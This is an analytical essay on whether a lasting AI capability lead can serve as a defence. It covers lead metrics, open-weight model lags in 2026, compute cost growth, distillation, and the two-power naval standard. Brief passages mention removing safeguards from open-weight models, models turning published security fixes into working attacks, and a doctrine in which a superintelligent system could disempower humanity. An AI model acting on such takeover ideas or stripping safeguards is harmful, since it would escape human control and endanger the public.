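# The Cost of Keeping a Permanent Capability Lead as a Defence

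## The idea of defending by staying ahead

Defending by staying ahead means keeping a better version of a dangerous technology than any attacker has, and relying on it to counter theirs. Armies, codemakers and antivirus companies have all used some form of this strategy. It has become common in discussions of artificial intelligence, where systems improve quickly and the same skills often serve both attack and defence.

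In its simplest form, the AI version holds that a newer model can defend against attacks made with an older one. A model is a program that learns its behaviour from data. In a footnote to *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner says people have argued to her that GPT-6-level cyberdefence could stop GPT-5-level hacking, or that Claude 5's biomedical knowledge could produce vaccines against viruses engineered with Claude 4. GPT and Claude are the model series of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. Toner thinks this approach can work to some extent in some cases, but would make it one part of a wider effort to prepare society before a dangerous capability becomes widely available.

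Anthropic already does something close to this with *Project Glasswing*, which it describes as a way to give the defenders of critical software "a head start" with its newest model. In April 2026 it gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is strong at finding security flaws. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), those partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. In the same announcement, Anthropic predicts that many other AI companies will have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and closes with the hope of "a permanent advantage for defenders". It isn't obvious how a head start of 6 to 12 months would become permanent.

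The policy of giving defenders better AI than attackers is called differential access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) divides it into three approaches: promoting access, managing it, and denying it by default. A related but more ambitious idea is a protective AI, an advanced system that would guard a country or the whole world against harmful uses of AI or hostile AI systems.

### Three units for one lead

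A capability lead is the gap between a defender's best system and the best system any attacker has. There are three common ways to measure it.

- **Time.** How long ago did the leader reach the level where the follower stands now? Seen from behind, this is the follower's lag.
- **Level.** How many points separate the two on some scale of ability?
- **Spending.** How many times more does the leader put in? For AI the usual input is compute, meaning the computing operations that train or run a model. Effective compute multiplies this by the efficiency of the methods that use it.

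The research organisation Epoch AI found that in May 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability.

A lead can stay constant when measured in one unit while changing in another. In an invented example, a leader always spends ten times as much on compute as a follower. Each side's effective compute grows tenfold every year, and each tenfold increase halves a system's failure rate on a fixed task.

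| Year | Follower's failures | Leader's failures | Gap in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| 3 | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5 points |

The spending ratio is ten and the lag is one year in every row, but the gap in level halves each year. An official watching budgets would see a solid lead, while one watching test scores would see it shrinking, and both would be right. The leader still fails half as often as the follower, which matters a good deal if every failure is a disaster.

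Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, turn this observation into a theorem, under conditions even kinder to the leader. Their follower spends a constant amount on compute and gains only from better chips and methods, while the leader also raises its spending exponentially. Let $P(C)$ be performance at effective compute $C$, and let both start from $C_0$. The follower's effective compute grows by a factor $a$ each year and the leader's by a larger factor $b$. They call a metric "meek" if, for every such pair of growth rates and every starting point,

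$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0) \right] = 0$$

Any metric with a ceiling is meek, meaning that the gap eventually closes, because both sides approach the ceiling. A metric without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than $\log \log C$, which is very slow (this assumes a mild condition on the shape of the curve). On every other metric the gap persists or widens.

One set of test results can supply both kinds of metric. A success rate stops at 100%, so it is meek, and followers can catch up on it. But if $\epsilon$ is the error rate, reliability can also be measured in orders of magnitude, as $\log(1/\epsilon)$. That quantity rises roughly in proportion to $\log C$ and has no ceiling, so the leader's advantage keeps growing for as long as the trend holds. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that analysts have to decide what they value before they can say whether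 a gap is closing. The metric with a ceiling is the worrying one for a defender, because if the attack is a task of fixed difficulty, followers eventually perform it about as well as the leader does, however much the leader spends.

Real figures show the same split between computing capacity and model performance. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri notes that the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity. Yet over roughly a year to February 2025, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking fell from 9.3% to 1.7%.

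Time and level can also diverge when the field changes speed. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 for models without the newer step-by-step reasoning methods. At the faster rate a four-month lag is worth nearly 5 points, and at the slower rate only 2. (The conversion is rough. The measured gap in May 2026 was 8 points, probably because models improve in jumps when companies release them.)

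### Temporary leads, permanent leads and fixed targets

Many arguments for a lead require it to last only until it has served its purpose. *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, argues that a two-year American lead over China would leave a margin for caution, while a two-month lead would not. The leader could use some of that time to slow down and make its systems safe. Once its victory looked certain, it could offer rivals a share of the benefits in return for an agreement to stop the technology spreading.

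Other statements set no end date for the lead. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) dropped the old premise that America need only stay a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. For advanced chips, the new aim was "as large of a lead as possible". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for a 12-to-24-month American lead over China in AI, but objects to the word "race" because, it argues, the contest has no finish line. If that is right, the leader will have to keep paying for its lead indefinitely.

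A lead might become permanent without yearly upkeep if it grew on its own. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a view it calls the dominance doctrine, whose adherents expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead grows until rivals can't catch up. The leader could then force every rival programme to stop, by threat or by war. Unlike staying ahead of rivals who keep working, this would end the competition, and the cost would be that of subduing everyone else and keeping them subdued.

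Toner distinguishes between two targets an attacker might need to reach, the frontier and a fixed capability, and this is perhaps the most important distinction for defence. The frontier is whatever the most capable systems can do at a given date, so it moves, while a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid, stays the same. The cost of building the best model rises over time, but the cost of matching any level already reached falls steeply. Toner observes that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster today often runs on a gaming laptop a couple of years later.

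Toner compares AI with nuclear weapons. AI has developed as nuclear technology would have if advances had kept reducing the amount of uranium, and the degree of enrichment, that a bomb required. Inspectors could have begun by watching a few large facilities, but they would eventually have had to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

An attacker only needs to reach the capability level at which its attack works, which it can do years after the leader. Defending by staying ahead relies on the defender's newer systems having made that level harmless by then. This works only if the defender's extra capability actually stops an attack of fixed strength, and the length of the lead does not guarantee that.

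### Neighbouring strategies

Deterrence makes an attacker less willing to act. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a version for AI, called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states refrain from a bid for dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage it. The threat can work between equals, so no state needs a better model than its rivals.

Denial, or nonproliferation, means keeping the technology out of attackers' hands. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends doing this to terrorists and other malicious groups by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into the models. Toner objects that denying access to a fixed capability requires more invasive measures every year as that capability gets cheaper.

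Hardening makes the target more difficult to hurt. Examples include repairing software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Much of this work can be done without AI.

Actual programmes mix these approaches. Export controls on chips use denial to help maintain a lead, and Glasswing uses a lead to harden systems. The approaches differ in what remains once an attacker draws level. Repaired flaws stay repaired and a threat of retaliation still stands, but a defence that relied on the lead alone no longer works.

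### The argument in five premises

Abiri examines a related argument, that states should drop AI regulation to win the race, and lists the assumptions it depends on. The first, the "Durable Lead Assumption", is that a burst of speed can become a lead that rivals cannot quickly close. The case for a permanent lead as a defence depends on that assumption and several more.

1. The defender can stay first.
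2. Being first gives protection.
3. The defender can bear the cost indefinitely.
4. The protection reaches everything that needs it in time.
5. The defender's own system and institutions stay trustworthy.

All five have to hold together, and for as long as the danger lasts.

According to Abiri, those who think a defender can stay ahead point to the enormous capital that frontier models require, export controls, and the trouble customers have in switching platforms. Abiri replies that costs fall fast, much research is open, and researchers take their know-how with them when they change jobs. The defender would also have to stay ahead of every attacker in every year, including attackers it has not noticed.

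Whether being first protects anyone depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to do harm with what a defender must spend to prevent it. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds defensive AI promising against cyberattacks and fake media, but cautions that it may work poorly where the balance favours attackers. In those areas, a defender could be years ahead and still fail to prevent harm.

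Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that if both sides gain equally from a new technique, a tenfold gap in compute remains a tenfold gap. Better methods therefore don't let the leader spend less on compute and keep the same lead. If the follower doubles its budget, a leader who wants to keep the ratio must also double its own, which is ten times as large.

The fourth premise deserves more attention than it gets, because it can fail even while the lead holds. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the bottleneck in cybersecurity had shifted from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and repairing them. The company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Its programme covered about 200 organisations at the time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds that the benefit goes to those who can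 obtain, afford and operate the best systems. A country that depends on another state's AI can lose access to it through a single export decision.

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier in cyber capabilities by 6 to 7 months. The model could still turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, because the developers had published the fixes before users received the update. This delay left users exposed to flaws that the defenders had already fixed.

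The dominance doctrine assumes that operators will be able to control a superintelligent system. Amadori and colleagues identify this belief as what separates the doctrine from the view that such a system would destroy or permanently disempower humanity. They also doubt whether a state that won the race would remain stable internally. *Situational Awareness* warns that a rival who steals a model's weights needn't train its own, so a badly guarded lead can be lost in a day.

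Some of the premises conflict, because it is hard to guard a lead closely while sharing it widely. Protecting everything in time means giving the best system to a great many organisations, and each additional user is another way the capability might leak or be misused. Anthropic's programme, for example, admits only partners that meet the company's security requirements, and in June 2026 the company was delaying general release of Mythos-level capabilities because it had not yet developed strong enough safeguards.

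Malware, cryptography and signals intelligence are good fields for testing the premises. In each, defenders or codebreakers have spent decades trying to stay ahead of opponents who adapt, and the published record shows what the effort cost and how some of the leads ended.

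## How far ahead leaders are, and why leads shrink

The first premise is that the defender can stay ahead. Abiri doubts this, partly because costs fall fast, but falling costs also help the leader. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) built a small model in which the same progress keeps the leader ahead and gives everyone else all the capabilities the leader used to have. They adapted it from earlier work by Tucker and colleagues on AI that learns from less data.

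### One improvement, two effects

A developer invests $i$ dollars in training compute. Hardware prices determine how many operations that buys, $b = f_h(i)$, and the quality of the methods determines how well the finished model performs, $p = f_a(b)$. Putting one inside the other gives performance as a function of investment:

$$p = f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Chips get cheaper per operation and methods become more efficient, so any given budget buys a better model next year ($f_c^{t+1}(i) > f_c^t(i)$). Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. Any given level of performance also needs a smaller budget, which they call the access effect. Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

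Suppose a frontier company, a mid-sized firm and a hobbyist each have a fixed budget, and a model gains capability X once its performance passes a certain level. At first none of them can afford X. Cheaper chips and better methods bring it within the company's budget after one round of improvement, the firm's after a second and the hobbyist's after a third. By then the company is two rounds further on and may have found another capability, Y. The three stay in the same order, but all of them end up with X. With faster progress, the company would reach Y sooner and the hobbyist would also get X sooner.

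A leader stays ahead only while performance can still improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and more spending can add little to that. Near such a ceiling, the performance effect fades but the access effect continues, so followers catch up, as they do on the metrics that Fogelson and colleagues call "meek". Pilz and colleagues note that a company can still dominate its market after that, for instance because customers find switching inconvenient, but this doesn't help a defender because attackers don't need market share.

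For simplicity, the model assumes that budgets stay constant, everyone gets the same improvements, and developers can use only the models they train themselves. Dropping the first two assumptions favours the leader. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023, and few others could raise their budgets that much. Pilz and colleagues expected such exponential growth to last only a limited time. Leaders also began keeping their improvements to themselves. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4. Dropping the third assumption favours followers, who can download, steal or learn from models that others paid to train.

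### How much of a lead is compute

Pilz and colleagues drew their curves only as illustrations. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated real ones from 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know whether leading companies owe their position to private techniques or just to bigger computers. Their measure of ability is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. With $y_i$ as model $i$'s score, corrected for lucky guesses, and $c_i$ as its training compute, they fitted

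$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. On the right, $\delta_t$ captures methods that the whole field shared by period $t$, $\nu_j$ captures what developer $j$ does better than others, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remainder specific to model $i$. The estimate for $\beta_c$ is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A model that scored 50% would then score about 69%.

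The other terms can also be expressed as compute. An improvement of $\delta$ has the same effect as multiplying compute by $10^{\delta/\beta_c}$. Between the first and last periods in the data, $\delta$ rose by 0.69, so shared methods made everyone's compute 7.5 times as effective. Over the same time, the training compute of the top-scoring model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000.

The top model was Meta's Llama 2 70B at the start, scoring 30%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the end, scoring 85%. Compute alone accounts for more than the whole rise. The share of the top score explained by compute rose from 77% to 88%, which Mertens and colleagues summarise as 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. They conclude that a company or country is unlikely to stay dominant unless it has better access to compute than its rivals.

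I would not carry that percentage over to the end of 2026.

The compute figures for large closed models are outside estimates, and if the GPT-4.5 estimate is too high, the analysis overstates the role of compute. Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis without such estimates, and compute was still the dominant factor. A bigger limitation is that they left out the step-by-step reasoning models that have driven much of the progress since. Adding back the ten excluded models made the frontier look less dependent on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

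Methods matter much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on the exam fell 50-fold within the period, and with small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Shared methods and private techniques each account for roughly half of the 50-fold fall (on a logarithmic scale). Mertens and colleagues infer that capabilities may spread more slowly than people often assume, since a follower who only reads published papers gets a smaller reduction in compute.

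This may not slow attackers much, for two reasons. Most of the 809 models are open-weight, so an attacker can often download the efficient model without learning how to make one. The private techniques also include "teacher models", larger systems that help to train smaller ones, so part of the saving depends on earlier, much more expensive training that somebody else paid for.

### The lags of 2026

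Nobody can directly measure the gap between the best defender and the best attacker, because neither publishes a list of what it has. The usual substitute is the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model, which any attacker can download.

Epoch AI measured this gap for general capability in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures it for hacking skills, using an Epoch index built from about fifteen benchmarks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

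| Measured by | Ability | Date | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Some of the spread in estimates comes from how catching up is defined. For each day in its window, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because test scores are noisy, it resampled its data many times and treated the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This threshold favours the follower, and the estimated lead rises from four months to six if the open model's own score has to be higher.

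The measured lag also depends on the date. Raschka's leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 days had passed. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, and then it drops. It also depends on which follower is measured. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date.

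In AISI's tests of open models, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran models through simulated attacks on whole networks, including one of 32 steps that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

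The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the most capable open model for hacking at its release, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". This is compatible with AISI's finding. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from just before those jumps, so it was a few months behind the leading models but much less capable. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps on the same schedule.

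Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open models trailed the leaders by roughly 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, and by 4 to 6 months on public ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may tune them harder for public tests. If so, the headline figures understate the lag, and an attacker who tries something unusual with an open model may find it less capable than expected from its scores.

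It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's average rose slightly, from three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025 to four months in its later figure. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on one popular index and projected that the gap would reach zero on that date. Repeating the exercise over 18 benchmarks gave an average lag that had stayed flat at just under five months. When the date came, Raschka's figure for the gap was still 93 days.

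Comparisons over several years are unreliable. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits models from a particular era, so no single set of tests can measure models from every era.

Some recent reports suggest that the lag will grow. Most of the leading open models are Chinese. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai is behind schedule on its next flagship. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to increase from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months.

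A longer release cycle increases the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose Moonshot were the only follower and always arrived 64 days behind. Its average lag would be about five months if it released a model every six months, and about eight if it released one every twelve. On the twelve-month cycle, the lag would reach 14 months just before each release. But followers adapt. In late November, for example, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times its size.

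### What released models leave out

All these figures compare models that the public can use or download. Epoch AI cautions that leading companies don't always release their best systems, for safety, business or competitive reasons. Raschka notes that these companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company finishes a model three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it three months after the release, the company's real lead could be six months. The follower also takes some time to publish a finished model, which shortens the real lead again, and outsiders rarely know how long either delay is.

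Attackers can also be closer to the leader than the open models are. A hostile state may have a model it has never published, and a thief may have a copy of the leader's own. AISI adds that it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The published lags are therefore best read as estimates of how long it takes before anyone can have a given capability, and are a much weaker guide to the distance between two governments.

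After that wait, the price of a given capability keeps falling. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28, at advertised prices. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it is no longer possible to restrict AI's offensive hacking abilities to well-meaning people.

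### How capabilities leak

In Pilz and colleagues' model, followers catch up by waiting for training to get cheaper. They can also catch up more directly.

Published research is the oldest way for improvements to reach rivals, but it now reveals less. According to Pilz and colleagues, frontier companies had become so reluctant to share details by 2023 that improvements spread mainly through employees who changed jobs. Other improvements leaked, or rivals discovered them independently. This supports Abiri's point about mobile researchers more than the point about open research.

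Releasing a model's weights spreads the model itself rather than the method for making it. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model's full capability at once without paying to train it, and the developer can't take them back. AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines that nobody monitors. Theft has the same effect without the developer's consent, and Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, states and perhaps major terrorist groups to attempt it.

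Distillation means training one model on the answers of a more capable one. The follower doesn't need the leader's weights, only access to its product, which the leader usually wants to sell as widely as possible. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese developers are using distillation more widely, and that this could undercut American limits on chip sales. A leader's compute advantage matters less if followers can train on the answers of the models it used that compute to build.

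It is hard to tell how much of the catching up is due to distillation. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic blames distillation for how quickly Chinese rivals are closing the gap. But Anthropic competes with those rivals and was asking for tighter export controls at the time. The delay at Z.ai is better evidence, because it comes from the follower's side. A person familiar with the matter told reporters that the delay was partly due to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. However, this is a single anonymous source, and chip restrictions were also hurting the company.

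tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers. They would rather know what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. If most of the follower's progress is borrowed, a leader that slows down also slows the follower, and one that speeds up pulls the follower along. If most of it is homegrown, slowing down simply gives the lead away. A lag of four months is consistent with either.

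### The case that imitation is hard

The best argument for durable leads comes from military history. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue, against a common belief, that latecomers can no longer easily copy what the leader spent a fortune discovering. They say copying was fairly easy when weapons were simpler. Before the First World War, for example, Germany quickly built battleships that could rival Britain's new Dreadnought. Modern weapons have far more parts, which depend on one another so closely that a small error in one can ruin the whole weapon. Much of the knowledge needed to make them work is in the experience of large teams and can't be written down, so even a spy with the blueprints gets only part of it.

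Gilli and Gilli's modern case is the American F-22 stealth fighter, which entered service in 2005. Although China had access to far more foreign technology than imperial Germany did, and spied extensively, its answer, the J-20, entered service only in 2017, and they doubt that it matches the F-22. China had particular trouble with jet engines.

Some of this applies to AI. Pilz and colleagues note that a large computing budget doesn't guarantee a good model, because training at that scale is a difficult engineering problem. Mertens and colleagues found lasting differences between developers that published methods don't explain. The most advanced chips are also the kind of product that Gilli and Gilli describe, and a follower without them has to get more out of weaker hardware.

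A finished model is easier to copy or match than a fighter jet. Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself and needs only computers to run it, while someone who steals a fighter's plans still has to build the fighter. Distillation also has no real counterpart in aviation, because watching an F-22 fly doesn't teach anyone how to build one. And the compute needed for a modest exam score fell 50-fold in about two years, whereas a fighter from 2005 is still very hard to build two decades later.

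Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore supports a lead at the frontier better than a monopoly on any fixed capability. Even at the frontier, the measured lags in AI are months, compared with twelve years for the stealth fighter. But the AI lags may be short partly because Chinese developers have access to American chips and American models' answers. If they fall a year or more behind once they lose that access, imitation in AI is harder than the lags of 2026 suggest.

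## How the cost of a fixed lead grows

A one-year lead costs far more than three times as much as a four-month lead. Effective compute grows exponentially, so each extra month of lead multiplies the compute the leader needs. The example below uses round numbers and assumes two competitors who differ only in how much compute they have.

### What each extra month costs

Suppose the follower's effective compute grows by a factor $G$ every year, and the leader has $R$ times as much. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown by a factor of $R$. If that takes $L$ years, then

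$$G^L = R, \qquad L = \frac{\ln R}{\ln G}$$

A plausible value for $G$ is 12. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about 5-fold a year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Multiplying the two gives a range of 10 to 30 for $G$. The value is 12 if methods improve 2.4-fold a year, which is near the bottom of their range.

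The table shows how many times the follower's effective compute the leader needs.

| Lag to maintain | G = 6 | G = 12 | G = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 1 year | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| 2 years | 36 | 144 | 900 |

At $G = 12$, a leader can stay four months ahead with a little over twice its rival's effective compute. The American lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic recommends would require 12 to 144 times China's effective compute, if the lead had to come from compute alone.

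When the field advances faster, keeping a rival the same number of months behind takes more compute. If $G$ rose from 12 to 30, a leader with 12 times its rival's compute would be less than nine months ahead instead of a year, and would need two and a half times as much compute to get the year back. Its advantage in level would be the same, since $R$ hasn't changed. But hospitals and power companies need time to install repairs, and the shorter lead would give them less of it.

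There is some evidence for a lower $G$. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public training data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over the period, better data made compute 12 times as effective, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as effective. If those gains multiply, they come to about 1.9-fold a year, which would put $G$ between 9 and 10. A one-year lead would then take slightly less compute, 9 or 10 times the follower's. Private methods may well have improved faster than the public ones tested.

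### The leader's bill follows the rival's

If both sides pay the same price for chips and use the same methods, $R$ is also the ratio of their training costs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Training compute grows faster, mostly because a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Suppose the strongest rival spends $1 billion on its best model today and then follows this cost trend.

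| Year | Rival | Leader, 4 months ahead | Leader, 1 year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1bn | $2.3bn | $12bn |
| 1 | $3.5bn | $8bn | $42bn |
| 2 | $12bn | $28bn | $147bn |
| 3 | $43bn | $98bn | $515bn |

Both leads stay the same length, but the leader's costs rise more than fortyfold in three years. The growth of the rival's budget sets that rate. If the rival stopped raising its budget, the leader could stop too. If a newcomer with more money appeared, the leader would have to match the newcomer's growth instead.

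The leader also pays much more for each level of capability than the follower does. In the last column, the leader spends $12 billion in year 0 on a model that the rival can equal a year later for $3.5 billion. With a two-year lead, it would spend $144 billion on a model that the rival can later equal for about $12 billion.

A poorer follower falls further behind but still reaches any fixed capability. If its budget never grows, its effective compute still increases about 3.6-fold a year (1.49 × 2.4) through cheaper chips and better methods. If the leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the time the follower needs to match the leader's current level lengthens by about 11 months every year. Yet the follower reaches 12 times its own present effective compute in just under two years, whatever the leader does.

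### What the formula leaves out

Private methods let a leader stay ahead with less money. If they make each operation twice as productive, the leader can stay four months ahead while spending about 15% more than its rival. Differences of that size are realistic. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times as much.

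Companies guard these advantages closely. The research organisation METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Secrecy also adds a continuing expense, since the leader has to keep replacing the techniques that get out.

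When a scale has a ceiling, the gap in level shrinks to almost nothing near the top, as it does on the metrics that Fogelson and colleagues call "meek". The formula can still give a lag of a year there.

Leakage shortens the lag below what spending would predict. Abiri's figure of ten times China's computing capacity implies a lead of about 11 months at $G = 12$, but the leading open models, most of them Chinese, have measured lags of three to seven months. Distillation and smuggled chips could explain part of the difference, and so could American companies splitting their country's capacity among several competing developers and millions of customers. The comparison is too rough to separate these causes, but it suggests that a leader gets fewer months for its money than the formula predicts.

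### Moore's law and the two-power standard

The formula takes the speed of the field as given, but maintaining that speed can get more expensive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the progress of several technologies with the research effort behind it. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They estimated the effort by dividing the research spending of the main chip companies by the wage of skilled workers. Keeping the same pace took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

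That works out to about 7% more effort every year, which is much slower than the growth in AI training costs. Chip buyers paid for it for decades. But an industry can afford to keep advancing even when its leading company can't stay ahead. Intel, which led for most of that time, lost its manufacturing lead to Taiwan's TSMC in the late 2010s.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model of AI competition, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. If that is about right, a leader who answers a challenge by trying to go twice as fast needs four times the research compute it needs to keep its current pace.

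Britain once defined its lead explicitly by what its rivals had. The Naval Defence Act of 1889 adopted the two-power standard, which required the Royal Navy to have at least as many battleships as the next two largest navies combined, then those of France and Russia. The programme cost £21.5 million and included ten battleships. Lord George Hamilton, the minister in charge, hoped the programme's size would discourage competition. France and Russia built twelve battleships between them over the same period, and in 1894 Britain began a second and more expensive programme.

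Then Germany, the United States and Japan also built large fleets. Britain reduced the number of navies it had to guard against by forming an alliance with Japan in 1902 and reaching agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made every older battleship obsolete. Britain had more of these older ships than any other navy, so Germany could compete from a much more equal start. Britain's annual naval spending rose from about £13 million in the late 1880s to over £50 million in 1914. By 1912 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the navy, was telling Parliament that the aim was to have 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany alone. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain accepted equality with the United States.

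In one sense the policy succeeded, since Britain kept to the standard for about twenty years and still had the largest fleet when war came in 1914. It gave up the larger ambition because it could not outbuild several growing industrial economies at once, however much it improved its ships. An AI leader would have to renew its advantage more often, because a frontier model leads for months, while a battleship served for many years. A rival could also obtain a frontier model by downloading it, which was impossible with a battleship.

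### Who pays in 2026

Unlike a navy, a frontier AI company sells the capability that keeps it ahead. If customers pay for the lead, its cost could grow for a long time without anyone having to vote for the spending.

Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI has so far kept up with their growing spending on compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's computing bill at close to $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year, and Epoch AI reports that the company committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the two companies' combined revenue at an annual rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It had tripled in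 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025.

Even so, revenue doesn't always cover the costs. You and Bye estimate that OpenAI's revenue was just over $40 billion a year in August, less than the roughly $50 billion it had committed to compute for 2026. Epoch AI notes that in December 2025, Anthropic's own "optimistic" projection for that year was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion.

Investors and lenders cover the difference. The largest cloud companies rent computing power to AI developers, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts their capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion.

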